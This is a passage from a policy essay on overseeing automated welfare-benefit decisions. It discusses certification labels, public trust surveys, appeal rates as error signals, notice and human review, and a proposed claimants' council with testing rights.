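The city ran the pilot despite the council's objections and stopped because of the results. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* would give objectors more weight, since it argues that developers should keep open the option of not building a system if disagreement persists. But the pilot produced evidence that convinced the people who had wanted the system. The pilot would have been harder to defend if it had lasted two years, as Michigan's system did, or had taken money from people automatically.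 Stopping the model doesn't prove that the city now treats applicants fairly, because caseworkers can be biased too.

### Whether a certificate helps users judge

A certificate may not protect people who can't examine a system themselves. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of the seals that sites display to reassure visitors, with about half a million other sites. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated tests for problems such as spyware and spam. Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

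Edelman attributes this to TRUSTe's loose checks on applicants and to dubious sites having the most to gain from a seal. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. The seal of BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, was a mildly good sign. The data are from the mid-2000s, and SiteAdvisor's tests covered only some of the privacy practices that TRUSTe certified. But in 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

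People may trust a label even if they know little about the checks behind it. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. Participants considered AI systems for low-stakes and high-stakes uses, with and without a label showing that the system had passed an audit. The label increased their trust and their willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy but would do less to show whether the system worked well.

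The survey measured whether a label raises trust, but not whether it helps people tell good systems from bad ones. If a lenient evaluator's label reassures people as much as a strict one's, labels will help bad systems most. Making the test compulsory at least avoids the problem that dubious developers are the most eager to apply.

A certificate could harm benefit claimants. They can't use it to choose another system, and it may persuade them that a refusal must be correct. The agency should therefore leave the certification seal off its letters and tell claimants the measured rate of wrong refusals and how to appeal.

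### What people think of AI in government

The British experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* found that stressing efficiency can raise people's trust in government while reducing their sense of control. Its 1,198 participants each read three scenarios, about taxes, welfare and bail.

On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.21 when human officials did the work and 3.71 when AI made it more efficient. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to 4.50. Adding a warning about one of AI's risks had larger effects. When people read that the state might come to depend on AI and lose its own skilled staff, their sense of losing control rose to 5.43, and their trust fell below the 3.21 recorded for human officials. The share who felt a lack of control rose from 45% to 82%. With any of the three warnings, about two-thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI.

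These are immediate reactions to invented services, and people might have worried less if the text had described the safeguards as well as the dangers. Still, an agency that cares mainly about public trust has a reason to advertise its savings and say little about how hard its decisions are to challenge.

The general public may also want something different from what claimants want. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for faster benefit decisions. Most would accept a small loss, but claimants were less willing to accept AI. People who had never claimed overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A minister who relies on a poll of all voters could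 therefore choose a faster and less accurate system than claimants want.

### What appeals reveal

If 2,000 of the benefit agency's claimants are wrongly refused and 10% of them appeal, the agency learns of only 200 errors, even if every appeal succeeds. A director who counted only successful appeals as errors would report an error rate of 0.2%, well below the agency's limit of 0.5%, although the true rate is 2%.

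Appeals can also mislead the agency about whom the software harms. Suppose that 900 of the 2,000 people wrongly refused have irregular earnings, and only 3% of them appeal because they are short of time and advice, which produces 27 appeals. If the other 1,100 make 173 appeals, people with irregular earnings account for 45% of the wrong refusals but only about 14% of the appeals. An agency that fixed the faults with the most appeals first would fix the one affecting these people last.

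A fall in appeals isn't necessarily good news either, because the agency could halve the number by adding a ten-page form. Appeals therefore can't replace the audit office's monthly sample of refusals, which includes people who never complain. Appeals are more useful for finding the causes of errors, since a claimant often knows which fact the software got wrong.

### Notice, explanation and human review

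A claimant can't challenge the software's part in a decision if she doesn't know it was used. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, report that a 2024 memorandum required federal agencies to provide notice, human review, an appeal and a way to opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but dropped the requirements for notice and an opt-out.

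Gaikwad and colleagues also examined how North Carolina governs its own AI systems, interviewing nine members of the state's AI council and analysing 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document states that it creates no enforceable right, so a benefit claimant who isn't notified can't use it to demand notice. She can still appeal under ordinary benefits law, but she has little reason to question the AI if nobody has told her about it. The state's July 2026 plan recommends telling benefit claimants about AI by March 2027 and says that AI should not make final decisions on benefits. As of September 2026, these were only recommendations.

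The researchers warn that a public list of AI systems could win people's trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge those systems. For any policy, they suggest asking who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct a mistake. A public list answers at most the first two questions.

A notice needs to include an explanation that the claimant can check. A claimant told only "Your income is too high" has little to check. If the notice says "We counted $2,900 of earnings in March, from the payslip you sent on April 2," she can reply that the payslip covered two months. If Michigan had shown Grifka its arithmetic in a letter he was likely to read, he could have pointed out the error in one sentence.

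The benefit agency could also give claimants a limited way out by letting them ask for a caseworker to decide without the software. If 5% did so and each claim took an hour, the agency would need about three more caseworkers, costing around $250,000 a year. The audit office could then watch for groups that opt out unusually often. But if the software gives an answer in three weeks and a caseworker takes eight, people who can't pay the rent will feel they have to accept the software.

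Human review is useful only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree. Michigan's partly human decisions had a 44% error rate, which shows how little human review may achieve. Charette also describes an automated system for rating American veterans' disabilities. Staff overrode its ratings in only 2% of 1.4 million cases. The system erred in the veterans' favour, giving many higher ratings than a human assessor would have, so harshness towards claimants does not fully explain the staff's reluctance to intervene.

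In 2023 the US Labor Department issued guidance that bars states from letting such software decide unemployment claims without human review, according to Kohl. Each month, the audit office could test this review by adding 50 invented claims that the software wrongly recommends refusing. If caseworkers accept 30 of these recommendations, the agency needs to give them more time or better training, or show them the claim before the recommendation.

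### Appeals that help other people

An appeal should be possible for someone who has moved house, has no lawyer and works during office hours. The deadline should start when the claimant learns of the decision, not when the agency posts a letter. Claimants also need free advice. Michigan gave people accused of unemployment fraud a right to free legal representation only in 2017, after most of the damage had been done.

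A successful appeal normally helps one person, but the agency can use it to help others by searching for refusals with the same cause. If a judge finds that the software counted a two-month payslip as one month's income, the agency should identify every refusal since launch that involved such a payslip and reopen those cases without waiting for the claimants to ask.

The claimants' experience should also shape later tests. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a public record that links each concern people raise to a change in the system and to a test that evaluators can repeat on every new version. In the benefit case, an adviser might report that the software misreads payslips from employers who pay every four weeks. The testing firm would write 30 claims with such payslips and run them on each release to check that the fault hasn't returned.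 Mushkani would also let chosen community members pause particular functions, and would pay people for as long as their tests remain useful.

Mushkani developed the proposal from the records of four urban planning projects. The projects mostly documented participation in narrative reports, which an outsider could not easily trace to changes in the systems. Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works for a deployed system. The repeated tests are the easiest part to adopt, because software companies already test whether old faults have returned.

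### A claimants' council

The state should set up a claimants' council with a formal role in testing. Before each evaluation, the council would propose groups of claimants and types of error to test, and the audit office would have to include them or publish its reasons for refusing. The council should also see the draft evaluation boundary. Its members may notice, for instance, that a finding for people who apply online doesn't cover those who use a computer at the library with a volunteer's help.

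The council also needs the right to demand a new evaluation, paid for from the audit office's reserve for backchecks. One possible trigger is ten successful appeals in a month. If 10% of wrongly refused people appeal and all of them succeed, software at the 0.5% error limit leads to about four successful appeals a month and reaches ten in only about 1% of months. Software with a 2% error rate leads to about 17 and reaches ten in 97% of months. But if only 3% appeal, the same software leads to five a month and reaches ten in only about 3% of months. The council should therefore be able to demand one extra evaluation a year without meeting any numerical trigger.

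Participation causes delay, which reduces the agency's savings and makes claimants wait longer for decisions. As with the audit office's test, most of this delay can be avoided if the council does its work while the company is still building the software. The council should also have a fixed time to comment.

Members may also be unrepresentative. People with spare time, confidence and good English are more likely to volunteer, and organisations that speak for claimants have their own interests. A council of current recipients would also leave out everyone the software wrongly refused. The state could fill half the seats by drawing names at random from recent applicants, including those it refused, and give the rest to advice groups. Paying 12 members $40 an hour for five hours a month would cost about $29,000 a year, which is small compared with $200,000 for a test. Even a well-chosen council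 can't speak for every claimant, which is another reason to keep the random sample of refusals.

Most claimants lack the expertise to tell whether 3,900 test claims are enough, or whether the developer has already seen them, so the council needs a technical adviser. The audit office should pay the adviser, so that the adviser doesn't depend on the agency. But claimants know things that the engineers may not, such as what a zero-hours worker's payslips look like or what happens to a family when a payment arrives six weeks late. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that other people are poor at guessing what claimants would accept.

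The council shouldn't have the final word on everything. Wrong refusals harm its members, but taxpayers bear most of the cost of wrong approvals, so members might favour software that approves almost anyone. The director should keep the decision to launch, and the legislature should approve the limits on both kinds of error. If the director launches over the council's objection, the state should publish the objection with the test results, and the audit office should check within three months whether the council was right.
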